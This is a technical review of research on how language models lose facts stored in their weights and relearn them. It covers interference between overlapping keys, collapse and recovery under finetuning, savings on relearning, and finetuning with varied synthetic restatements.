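Unlike the other two groups, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, followed facts from the moment a model learned them. This is the experiment with twenty successive rounds of training in which log-probability gains survived. They trained the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on invented facts, most of which conflict with common knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

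Some runs taught every fact by repeating one statement in two formats. Others used 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. The researchers then asked the models new questions, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid. Under strict grading, the model had to give the exact conclusion, and restating the fact did not count.

After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen correctly if it had learned them all from repeated statements. With varied examples, it answered 46%. A separate experiment showed that the training of the later facts made the difference. The researchers taught a fact in one of the two ways and then taught ten more in one of the two ways:

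| How the original fact was taught | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures are strict accuracy on the original fact at the end. How the model had learned that fact had little effect on accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues warn that the repeated statements also changed the weights more, which could explain some of the difference between the columns.

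In the runs with repeated statements, there were 54 cases, across three repetitions of the experiment, in which the model failed every strict question about a fact. A median of 69% of the log-probability gain survived in these cases. Of the 327 wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact taught later, which suggests that later training had changed how the model answers questions more than what its weights store.

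A model can keep 69% of its gain in a sentence's log probability and still become far less likely to produce that sentence. If training raises the log probability from −40 to −5 and 69% of that gain remains, the sentence is about 30 billion times more probable than before the model learned it, but about 50,000 times less probable than just afterwards.

Some of the remaining gain may be unrelated to the particular fact. Training on twenty rounds of invented statements probably makes the model better at predicting any new statement in the same style, much as the model that Banaei and colleagues trained on arXiv papers got better at predicting unseen ones. Comparing each sentence with similar ones that the model never saw would remove this effect. Repeating one statement for many steps also strengthens the model's memory of its exact words, and a model can retain part of a sentence without the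 link that makes it a fact.

The training also damaged the model's general performance. Even the gentler of the two methods, which used varied examples, lowered accuracy on a mixed set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62% after twenty rounds. Some failures may therefore come from a weaker general ability to answer questions. However, when the researchers put the taught facts back into the prompt, the same model correctly answered 77% of the questions that required applying or combining them, so it could still use facts it was given.

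O'Neill and colleagues say they did not show that the forgotten facts can be recovered. They cite research on knowledge editing, which deliberately replaces a fact in a model's weights. In that research, disabling under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits, so the old answers had clearly survived in those cases. Their own 54 cases show a surviving preference for certain sentences, but testing whether that preference helps the model relearn the facts requires a separate experiment.

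## How can training on new facts hide old ones?

Training on new facts can damage the stored record of an old fact. It can also change a mechanism the model uses to recall many old facts, so that the facts stay in the weights but the model gives other answers. To tell these cases apart, researchers often treat the network as an associative memory, a store that takes in one list of numbers, the key, and returns another, the value. In the lighthouse example, the subject (the Skarvoy lighthouse) and the relation ("who designed it") form the key, and the answer, Brandvold, is the value.

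### Keys and values in the weights

A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward layers (MLPs) process each token's hidden state separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers that supply facts. They had GPT-2 XL complete 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal result at a time to its value without the noise. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP layer's output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with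 1.6 for an attention layer's output.

The researchers then treated one MLP layer as an associative memory and calculated the weight change that would attach a new value to a subject's key, such as Paris to the Space Needle. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. A successful edit shows that the layer can store a fact, but not that pretraining stored it there. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the research on probing and editing as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. Attention layers can store facts too. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact in an artificial task if either its attention layer or its MLP has enough weights.

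Their simplest memory is a grid of weights

W = Σᵢ uᵢ kᵢᵀ,

where kᵢ is the key of fact i, uᵢ is the list of numbers that stands for its answer, and uᵢkᵢᵀ is the grid of all products of an entry of uᵢ with an entry of kᵢ. To look up fact j, the network multiplies W by its key:

W kⱼ = uⱼ (kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ (kᵢ · kⱼ).

If the keys have length 1, the result is the right answer plus a small amount of every other answer, in proportion to how much the keys overlap. Perpendicular keys would not interfere, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d of them. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random keys, which are only roughly perpendicular, a d × d grid of weights can store on the order of d² facts. Storing this many facts requires some overlap between keys, so a new fact can disturb an old one.

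### How one new fact disturbs an old one

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* works out the size of the disturbance. A training step on a new fact adds

ΔW = η (u_new − ū) k_newᵀ

to the memory, where η is the step size and ū is the average of all answers, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For an old fact, the score of any candidate answer y then changes by

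η · [u_y · (u_new − ū)] · (k_new · k_old).

The term in brackets determines which answers' scores rise, and the overlap between the keys determines how much of that rise carries over to the old fact. Teaching a model that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece as the location of Milan, because the two names produce similar keys.

The researchers tested this on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They taught it the countries of up to a million invented places, then asked it about real places it had previously located correctly. Some invented names spliced real ones together (Bergamo and Pasadena make Bergadena), and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on the real places fell by 39 points after training on spliced names, and by at most 4 after training on identifiers. The model learned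 all the new facts in both cases, so a shortage of storage space cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' findings for web addresses agree with this. When the researchers replaced one or two tokens of each spliced name with identifier tokens, the drop in accuracy was between these two results.

A model stops recalling an old fact when the combined disturbance from learning new facts exceeds the old fact's margin, which is how far its answer scores above the strongest competing answer. Disturbances from many new facts partly cancel, so their combined size typically grows only with the square root of the number of new facts. On this account, a fact with twice the margin should remain recallable after training on four times as many new facts.

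Interference of this kind explains how a model loses individual facts, but not how it can lose nearly all its old answers within a few dozen steps and then recover many of them.

### A collapse that leaves the facts in place

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that such a collapse in accuracy can be misleading. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 other invented people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

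To test whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from many points during training, finetuned each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the finetuning could restore the ability to answer such questions but could not supply the test answers. Copies from the first 150 steps of training recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and the copy from the end recovered to 96%. The researchers call this recoverable loss spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task.

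This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but "task alignment" describes what the model lost better than why it lost it. The weight changes offer some clues. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training, as if undoing it. Later steps changed the lower layers in almost perpendicular directions. Freezing the lower layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, so changes there caused part of the collapse.

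### Collapse, recovery and erosion

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, models recovered old facts without further training on them. The training biographies give each invented person six attributes, such as birth year and work city. Each attribute has between 127 and 221 possible values, which the researchers randomly split into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A took their values from one half, and the 2,000 in set B from the other. For example, if Boston is in A's half of the work cities, nobody in B works in Boston.

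The researchers trained a small eight-layer transformer on A and B together until it recalled every fact. They then finetuned it on 500 new people, without repeating any old biography. When the new people's values came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the values came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

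- **Collapse:** recall of A fell to 12% in about 50 steps, when the model had learned fewer than half of the new facts.
- **Recovery:** as the model learned the rest of the new facts, recall of A partly returned.
- **Erosion:** recall of A then declined slowly for the rest of the run.

A version of the transformer with MLP layers showed the same pattern less drastically. Its recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, then gradually declined to about 75%.

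### A model small enough to solve

To explain these phases, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory with only two grids of weights. Each fact i has the key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is a direction that all facts share and eᵢ is a random direction of its own. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Real keys should share a part like μ because questions about the same attribute use similar words. The model turns a key into probabilities for every possible answer:

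hᵢ = W₁ kᵢ,  pᵢ = softmax(W₂ · √d · hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖).

W₁ produces the hidden state hᵢ, which normalization rescales to the fixed length √d. W₂ then gives each answer a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The simulations used d = 128, α = 0.5, 128 facts per set, and 32 possible answers split into two halves of 16.

Finetuning trains the model only on the new facts. For each new fact b, let δ_b be the direction in which a change of its hidden state would raise the prediction error fastest. A step of size η on n new facts changes W₁ by −(η/n) Σ_b δ_b k_bᵀ. The hidden state of an old fact a is W₁k_a, so it moves as well, although the fact is not in the training data:

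Δh_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

The overlap k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair of facts. The shared direction contributes exactly α, while the remaining terms involve random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in 128 dimensions. Replacing each overlap by α gives

Δh_a ≈ −η α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the errors δ_b. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on a, so all the old hidden states move by the same amount in the same direction. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift.

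The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push the model in the same direction. They do at first, because the model spreads its guesses about new people over both halves of the answers, and all the right answers are in B's half. Every new fact therefore pushes probability towards that half. The corrections towards a particular answer within that half differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel. When the new answers come from both halves, the pushes towards the two halves cancel too.

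The model also learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each individual fact. The part of the errors that the facts share reaches every hidden state with weight α (1/2 here), whereas each fact's own error reaches that fact's hidden state with weight 1/n (1/128 here).

### Why the shift favours the new answers

Ignoring normalization for now, shifting every hidden state by the same vector changes each answer's score by the same amount for every old fact. Suppose someone in A works in Boston, which scores 6, while the next-best city in A's half scores 4 and the best city in B's half scores 3. If the shift adds 4 points only to the cities in B's half, the best of them now scores 7 and the model gives the wrong answer, but Boston still has the highest score in A's half.

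The simulation shows the same pattern. When accuracy on A was lowest, the model answered only 17% of A's facts correctly, but for 93% of A's facts the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. The facts in B mostly survived because the shift raised the answers in B's half by roughly the same amount.

Normalization makes the collapse worse. It fixes the length of the hidden state, so a larger shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. At the lowest point of the collapse, this part was about a third smaller.

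### Why the shift recedes

The same fixed length later reverses the shift. Let s be the length of the shift and σ the length of a new fact's own part. Palit and colleagues derive

ds/dt = α√d · σ (σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

The shared margin γ_sh measures how much more the shared direction favours the right answers than the answers the model currently predicts, averaged over the new facts. The individual margin γ_ind measures the same for each fact's own part. All the other quantities are positive, so the shift grows when σγ_sh − sγ_ind is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

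Early in finetuning, γ_sh is positive because the shared direction points to the correct half of the answers. The individual margin γ_ind is negative because the model confidently gives wrong answers about the new people. Both terms make the shift grow. Once the model's answers are in the correct half, γ_sh falls to about zero, since the shared direction does not distinguish among the 16 answers there.

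Meanwhile, the model slowly learns each new fact, and γ_ind becomes positive. A large shift now leaves less length for the correct individual parts, so training reduces the shift to improve predictions on the new facts. The old hidden states carry the same shift, so it shrinks there too, and the model recovers many of A's answers. A fuller version of the equation, which tracks each new fact separately, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

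Removing any of the three ingredients changes the course of forgetting in the minimal model:

| Change to the minimal model | Recall of A |
|---|---|
| Keys share little (low α) | Declines gradually, without a collapse |
| New answers come from both halves | Declines gradually, without a collapse |
| No normalization | Collapses and never recovers |

Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, so a positive individual margin no longer shrinks the shift.

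Recovery is incomplete even with normalization, because the force that reverses the shift disappears once the model has learned the new facts, and because W₂ acquires its own bias towards the new answers, which nothing reverses. With W₂ frozen, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

Erosion comes from the small random overlaps that the approximation left out. They shift each old hidden state in a slightly different direction, and no term in the equations reverses the shift. When the minimal model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. This is the same interference as between Bergadena and Milan.

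In the Bergadena experiments, too, old places rearranged relative to each other rather than simply moving together. The new answers were countries that also appeared in the old facts, so training probably did little to push the places as a group towards a separate set of answers.

When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every training update of the minimal model, they prevented the collapse but not the erosion. After 5,000 steps, recall of A was 45% with this intervention and 51% without it.

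### Removing the shift in a small transformer

If this account is right, subtracting the common shift should make the old facts reappear. Palit and colleagues tested this in the eight-layer transformer by measuring how the score of every possible answer had changed for each of A's facts since finetuning began. They averaged these changes over all of A's facts about the same attribute, such as work city, and subtracted the average. The collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. When they kept only the average, the collapse and recovery both appeared, but the collapse was shallower than in the real run. The shift alone brought many old facts close to failing, and the changes specific to each fact then made them fail.

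The timing of the recovery also fits this explanation. When the researchers varied the learning rate and batch size, the bottom of the collapse moved from step 34 to step 100, but in each case the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. Recovery therefore started once the model had learned a certain share of the new facts, rather than after a set number of steps. That share depends on the number of new facts, since with 125 new people instead of 500 the model had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return.

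These direct causal tests are strong evidence for the mechanism in this transformer. But the researchers built the split between the answers into the data, so the tests don't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

### The same edit in a pretrained model

The researchers looked for the effect in OLMo 2 1B, which learned its facts from ordinary text. The old facts were 422 statements on topics such as headquarters and citizenship, and the model completed 87% of them correctly before finetuning. The researchers then finetuned it on one of two sets of new facts. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer. One set described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other named the manufacturers of real products, which the model did not already know.

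The old answers are now spread over many kinds of questions, so there is no single average to subtract. The researchers edited the weights instead. The update to a grid of weights (its values after finetuning minus its values before) is a sum of components, each of which responds to one input direction and writes in one output direction. If training on the new facts adds a common shift, much of that shift should be in the largest component. The researchers removed that component from the update to each of the 112 weight grids in the transformer's layers and tested the model again.

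| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference to the old facts. The component that mattered made up only about 15% of a typical update by squared size.

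The edit also removes part of what the model has just learned, so some of its benefit could come from reversing the finetuning. The researchers therefore compared the edited model with the unedited model at the point where it had learned the same share of the new facts. For real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both recalled 66% of the new facts, they recalled 79% and 72% of the old ones. The edit thus does more than reverse the finetuning, but stopping earlier would also have achieved most of the 24-point gain in the table at step 400.

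Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered after training on invented people, but with real products it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the shared margin. An invented person's name gives no hint of their employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model's guesses are in the right group of answers. Product names do contain hints, since a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shift keeps improving predictions and training does not reverse it.

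This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the result of the edit. The two sets of facts also differ in number and type, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. The edit also kept the model's performance on ordinary text close to its original level, so the removed component may contain general side effects of finetuning as well as the shift that hides facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe.

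### Decay with every unrelated step

A different result applies to training without a concentrated set of new answers. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, prove that a memorised sequence fades with every step on other text, under simplified conditions. They consider a single MLP layer that trains on one sequence at a time, with its input weights fixed. After m steps on other sequences, the score of the token that completes the memorised one has dropped by at least

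η · m · ε · c_min.

Here η is the learning rate, ε is the smallest overlap between the activations (the layer's internal values) for the memorised sequence and those for any other sequence, and c_min is the lowest probability the model can give to any token. The proof relies on the fact that each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of all others in proportion to their probability. Because the activations overlap, some of that reduction carries over to the memorised sequence.

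With a learning rate of 0.001, an overlap of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c_min can be at most 1/50,000, so the theorem guarantees a drop of only 0.002 over a million steps. It predicts the direction of the change but gives little information about its speed. It also assumes that the memorised token never comes next in any other sequence, but the tokens that make up "Brandvold" would appear in many other words and names.

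Ghosal and colleagues also observed the effect in a mixed stream of data. They trained a model with 344 million weights on children's stories and repeated one story every 40 steps. The model's error on that story fell at each repetition and rose again in between. The swings were smaller when they reserved some neurons for the story and switched them on for only a fraction of the other stories. This suggests that interference from the other stories caused much of the forgetting.

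### What should carry over to pretraining

Palit et al. and Zheng et al. studied finetuning on narrow sets of new data. Neither group tested shuffled pretraining, so what follows is inference.

Pretraining has two of the three ingredients, since transformers normalize their hidden states and keys for similar questions share structure. It lacks the third, a concentration of new answers. Shuffled batches mix many kinds of text, so their errors should push in many directions and largely cancel. In the closest condition that Palit and colleagues tested, finetuning on answers from both halves caused no collapse. Training on shuffled text should therefore rarely hide a large group of facts at once, and any common shift from an unusual batch should be brief, since the next batch would push in a different direction.

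Erosion should still occur, because it requires only small overlaps between keys and continuing prediction errors. The gradual fading that Chang and colleagues measured in real pretraining looks much more like erosion than collapse and recovery. If this is right, text about other lighthouses and Scandinavian engineers should weaken the model's memory of Ilse Brandvold more than the same amount of text about cooking. A fact that beats its rivals by a large margin should also last longer than one that barely beats them.

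The stages after pretraining are more likely to hide facts, because their data are narrower and much more like the data in the experiments. The result with real products suggests that further training may not bring the facts back, because mathematical text and code have many regularities that would keep a common shift useful.

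## Does a model relearn a lost fact faster than it learns a new one?

In the most careful experiment so far, a language model relearned partly forgotten facts faster than it learned comparable new ones, but this saved less than one training step out of about four. If relearning were no faster, re-exposure would just be teaching the facts from scratch.

### Savings in people and small networks

Psychologists call the reduction in effort savings. In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, used it to measure memories too weak to come to mind. He learned lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite each one twice without error, then relearned them to the same standard after a delay. Savings are the time he saved as a share of the original learning time:

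savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn.

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of syllables, he saved 58% of the original learning time after 19 minutes, about half after an hour, a third after a day and a fifth after a month. The curve he fitted to these figures flattens over time and never reaches zero.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, ran the same test on the addition network that had forgotten its ones sums while learning the twos. After the twos, their copy of the network got 12.5% of the ones right. They then trained it on the ones mixed with the threes, which it had not seen before. Within five rounds it got 97.5% of the ones right, but it did about as well on the threes. The better evidence for faster relearning is that it made fewer errors on the ones than on the threes over the first 25 rounds,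 while the two sets were equally hard for a fresh network. This advantage may come partly from practice with the digit 1 as an input, not from memory of particular sums.

Relearning some old facts can also restore others. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, taught a small network 100 random input-output pairs, then disrupted that knowledge by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, even just 10, the other old pairs at first improved almost as much. Learning the new pairs had moved the shared weights away from their old values, and retraining on any old pair moved them part of the way back.

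They calculated the size of the effect for a simpler network with no hidden layer. A tiny training step on one old pair improves another old pair, on average, a quarter as much as training on that other pair directly would. After a small amount of retraining on n pairs, each retrained pair has gained 1 + (n − 1)/4 units and each of the others n/4, so the others have gained n/(n + 3) as much as the retrained pairs. This is 94% for 50 retrained pairs and 77% for 10. The effect shrinks as retraining continues, and it nearly disappears if the inputs have little in common. Still, when an experiment retrains many lost facts together, we can't tell how much of a fact's recovery comes from its own trace.

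### One fact with three histories

Zhou designed his experiment to isolate the trace of a single fact. He used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 576 invented facts, made from six relations with eight possible answers each. He discarded any candidate fact whose answer the model already ranked first. He used 384 of the facts to choose his settings and kept the other 192 for the final test.

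Each fact went through up to three kinds of training. This is what they looked like for the fact that the element of Myrorak, an invented name, is zoridium:

| History | First group of statements | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | The element of Dalooq, another invented name, is zoridium |
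| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the control history, the model sees both names as often as in the learned history, but never the link between them. If the learned fact still comes back faster, familiarity with the names can't be the reason. The wrong history tests whether practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element helps, whatever the answer. Zhou rotated the histories across training runs so that he could compare the same fact under different histories and easy facts would not be concentrated in one group.

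He then trained all the models on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating any old ones. After 100 steps of this he retrained the model on each fact separately, using two statements of it, and tested it with differently worded prompts. His measure was the log-odds of the right answer,

L = ln[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the right answer's share of the probability that the model gives to the eight possible answers. For each fact he calculated the rise in L after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates and averaged the five figures.

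Learned facts gained 0.177 nats more than control facts, with similar results in three repetitions (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162). This small effect multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.19, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 54%. The advantage peaked after about two updates and had almost vanished by the sixteenth, when the model had learned both sets of facts.

Practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. Facts the model had earlier seen with a wrong answer gained no more than control facts (a difference of −0.002 nats), while learned facts gained 0.171 nats more than those with a wrong answer. But the wrong answer may have hindered later learning of the right one, hiding some benefit of the practice. Repeating the main comparison in this second experiment gave a difference of 0.170 nats, though in one of the three runs the result was too uncertain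 to rule out zero.

Zhou also expressed the advantage in training steps. A separate set of 192 facts that the model had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability share of 90%. Learned facts reached it about 0.69 updates sooner than control facts, or about 18% of the updates a never-seen fact needed. He did not measure the model after three updates, so this estimate depends on interpolation between the second and fourth.

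The 18% probably overstates the hidden trace. Learned facts started relearning from a higher probability than control facts, so they could reach 90% sooner even if they were learned no faster. The 0.177 nats are better evidence for a trace that ordinary questions would miss, because Zhou subtracted each fact's starting level.

### Why the forgetting was only partial

The model has a head start because it never completely forgot the old facts. At step 100 their log-odds were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats above those of the control facts, which makes their odds about one and a half times as high. Zhou chose that step because the gap was close to its smallest there. The gap later widened again, although the model saw none of the old facts, much as old facts collapsed and then recovered in the experiments of Palit and colleagues. Zhou's earlier tests, at wider intervals, missed the low point and found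 a smallest gap of 1.1 to 1.5 nats.

He tried to erase the rest by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This reduced the gap to 0.09, but it also lowered performance on both groups to chance and raised perplexity on the new text to about 1,900. The groups matched only because the model had stopped working, so he left this result out.

He originally planned to start relearning at a point where the model gave practically the same answers for learned and control facts. He set a limit of 0.03 on the distance between the two answer distributions, but the smallest distance in any usable model was 0.042. The limit turned out to be stricter than ordinary variation between training runs, since two models with the same history and different random seeds differed by 0.040.

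The groups didn't match at the start, so he adjusted for the gap statistically. When he compared learned and control facts that started from similar levels, the advantage grew to between 0.22 and 0.26 nats. The savings therefore don't seem to come from the head start, though he could adjust only for the differences he could measure.

The savings also did not follow the visible forgetting. They stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats from step 50 to step 250, while the gap in answers shrank and grew again. Before step 50 they were negative, because the model still knew the learned facts and had little left to gain. The steady savings fit the log-probability traces in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* and also show that a trace speeds up later learning. But the evidence comes from one small model, and training overwrote its invented facts for only a few hundred steps.

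### A forgotten language

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested savings in speech recognition models after a much more complete loss. They wanted to know why people adopted abroad as small children relearn the sounds of their birth language unusually fast, even if they remember none of it. They trained models with 109 million weights to transcribe one language, such as German, then abruptly switched the training to another, such as French.

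After 4,000 updates on French, the part of the model that processes sound was practically useless for German. Paired with the original German text predictor, it gave 25.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% when the predictor received scrambled input. Yet when returned to German, the fully trained models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English and then French. So most of the advantage came from the early training on German rather than from learning two languages.

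The traces were in the four lowest of the twelve sound-processing layers. Replacing those layers with ones from a French-only model reduced the advantage more than replacing any others. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers resist change because the layers above depend on them, and they expect weaker traces of higher-level knowledge such as grammar.

This is good evidence that savings can outlast a near-total loss of performance, but it isn't strong evidence about facts. Thousands of German words use the same sounds, and some of those sounds occur in French. Nothing else in a language model's training depends on who designed the Skarvoy lighthouse, so there is less reason to expect that fact to survive. The similarity between 14% and Zhou's 18% is probably a coincidence.

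### Facts and documents that return in cycles

*Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studied how repeated exposure to facts affects forgetting in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. The study used 23 types of fact, such as birthplaces and manufacturers, with 10,000 facts of each type, and taught the models one type after another in a repeating cycle. Models that started from random weights forgot each type almost as soon as the next one began, and further cycles barely helped. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they lost less with each cycle until they retained all 23 types.

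The researchers then pretrained a BERT model themselves and tested it during training. The model went from forgetting to retaining within the first 80,000 of 1.5 million steps. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) had reported a related effect in image networks, which forgot a task more slowly each time they retrained on it.

Cao and colleagues attribute models' long-term memory to pretraining. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. The facts came from Wikidata and BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so the pretrained models may already have learned some of them. If so, the experiment was partly a test of savings, but without the comparison needed to measure them. The study also found that models sometimes suddenly lost one type of fact, then recovered it as soon as they trained on another type. Most of these collapses followed training on types with very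 few possible answers, such as continents. Palit and colleagues' later work on concentrated answers offers an explanation.

Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found that a model can partly recover a forgotten document before seeing it again. They finetuned a one-billion-weight model on 100 news articles in a fixed order, taking ten training steps on each, and went through the series five times. In the second round, the model's error on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting.

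When a model trained repeatedly on a series of articles in a fixed order, its error on an article began to fall before that article came up again, while the model was training on the articles shortly before it in the series. The articles had no systematic connection in content, and the model never saw two of them together. After several rounds, however, training on one article also reduced the error on its neighbours, and the model's weights followed a spiral that passed near their earlier position once per round. This anticipatory recovery was stronger in larger models and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles in each round.

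When material returns on a fixed schedule, a model may recover some of it before relearning starts, so measurements of savings may include that earlier recovery. This effect is unlikely to restore forgotten facts in ordinary pretraining, which has no such schedule.

### Facts whose history nobody knows

Zhou invented his facts, so he could give each one several histories. A real fact has only one history in a given model, and that history is usually unrecorded. Suppose that Olmo 3 learns Ilse Brandvold's name after three updates on a page about the lighthouse. It may have learned the name that quickly because of savings from earlier learning, because it already knows a lot about Skarvoy, or because the name is easy to learn. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know how many updates the same name would take in a model that had never learned it.

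Saved checkpoints can partly show which facts a model once knew. A researcher could compare how fast the final model learns facts that some earlier checkpoint answered correctly and facts that none did. But the facts a model once knew tend to be more common and have more related knowledge around them, so they would probably be easier to learn anyway. Matching the groups for coverage and starting log probability would reduce this bias but not remove it.

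It is also unclear how Zhou's savings would change over a million steps of pretraining. They had fallen to 0.158 nats by step 400, and if they kept fading like the log-probability gains Chang and colleagues measured, little would remain after tens of thousands of steps. Facts learned in pretraining may last longer than Zhou's, though. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which tested eight methods for deliberately removing knowledge from models that handle text and images, found that pretrained knowledge faded more slowly than knowledge from finetuning.

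If a saving of about 18% did carry over, relearning a lost fact would still take about 82% of the training that a new fact needs. Anyone repairing many gaps would then have little reason to find out first which of the missing facts the model once knew.

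## Does finetuning on the missing material restore the facts?

Finetuning on the missing material restores many facts if the new text states them in varied ways, but far fewer if it only repeats the original pages. The best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B the answers to the 3,449 obscure questions that it mostly gets wrong. Each question's references include at least one Wikipedia page, and they used these pages, about 0.1% of Wikipedia, as training material.

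### Four ways to study a page

They compared four ways of turning the pages into training text:

- **Repetition:** the model trains on the original pages again and again.
- **Paraphrases:** a language model rewrites each page in different words, keeping every name, date and place and adding nothing.
- **Questions and answers:** a language model lists all the questions that the page can answer, each with a short answer.
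- **Active Reading:** a language model first proposes strategies for studying the page, then applies each strategy and writes out the result. For a page about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the strategies included a timeline of the winners, a song about them, and associations such as John Hopfield with the Hopfield network.

Active Reading has a general version, meant to help the model remember everything on the page, and a version for trivia competitions. In the trivia version, the model writes questions about every piece of information on the page, then writes a study strategy for each.

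For every method except repetition, the researchers generated 3.5 to 4 billion words, or at least a million words per test question. They then finetuned the model for 20,000 steps, or about 10.5 billion tokens. To protect the model's other abilities, they made one tenth of the training text general web text from DCLM, a collection made for pretraining. They later concluded that the web text was not strictly necessary at this scale, and the model scored a couple of points higher without it.

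| What the model trained on | Score | Questions right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.4% | 256 | |
| Original pages | 15.9% | 549 | 293 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 888 | 632 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 1,651 | 1,395 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 2,184 | 1,928 |
| Active Reading, trivia | 66.3% | 2,285 | 2,029 |

The original model got 3,193 questions wrong. Training on the original pages corrected a net 9% of these, and the trivia version of Active Reading corrected 64%. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tested each model every 2,000 steps and reported its best result.

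The original model, without finetuning, scored 65.9% with the right page in its prompt. After Active Reading, the model did about as well from memory. But 65.9% is a modest standard, because the original is a base model not trained to answer questions. An assistant with 70 billion weights scored 90.6% with the pages in its prompt.

### Why repeating a page helps so little

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, in that order. They then finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

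After 540 passes over the biographies, a model with 124 million weights predicted the first token of the facts with over 99% accuracy, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes.

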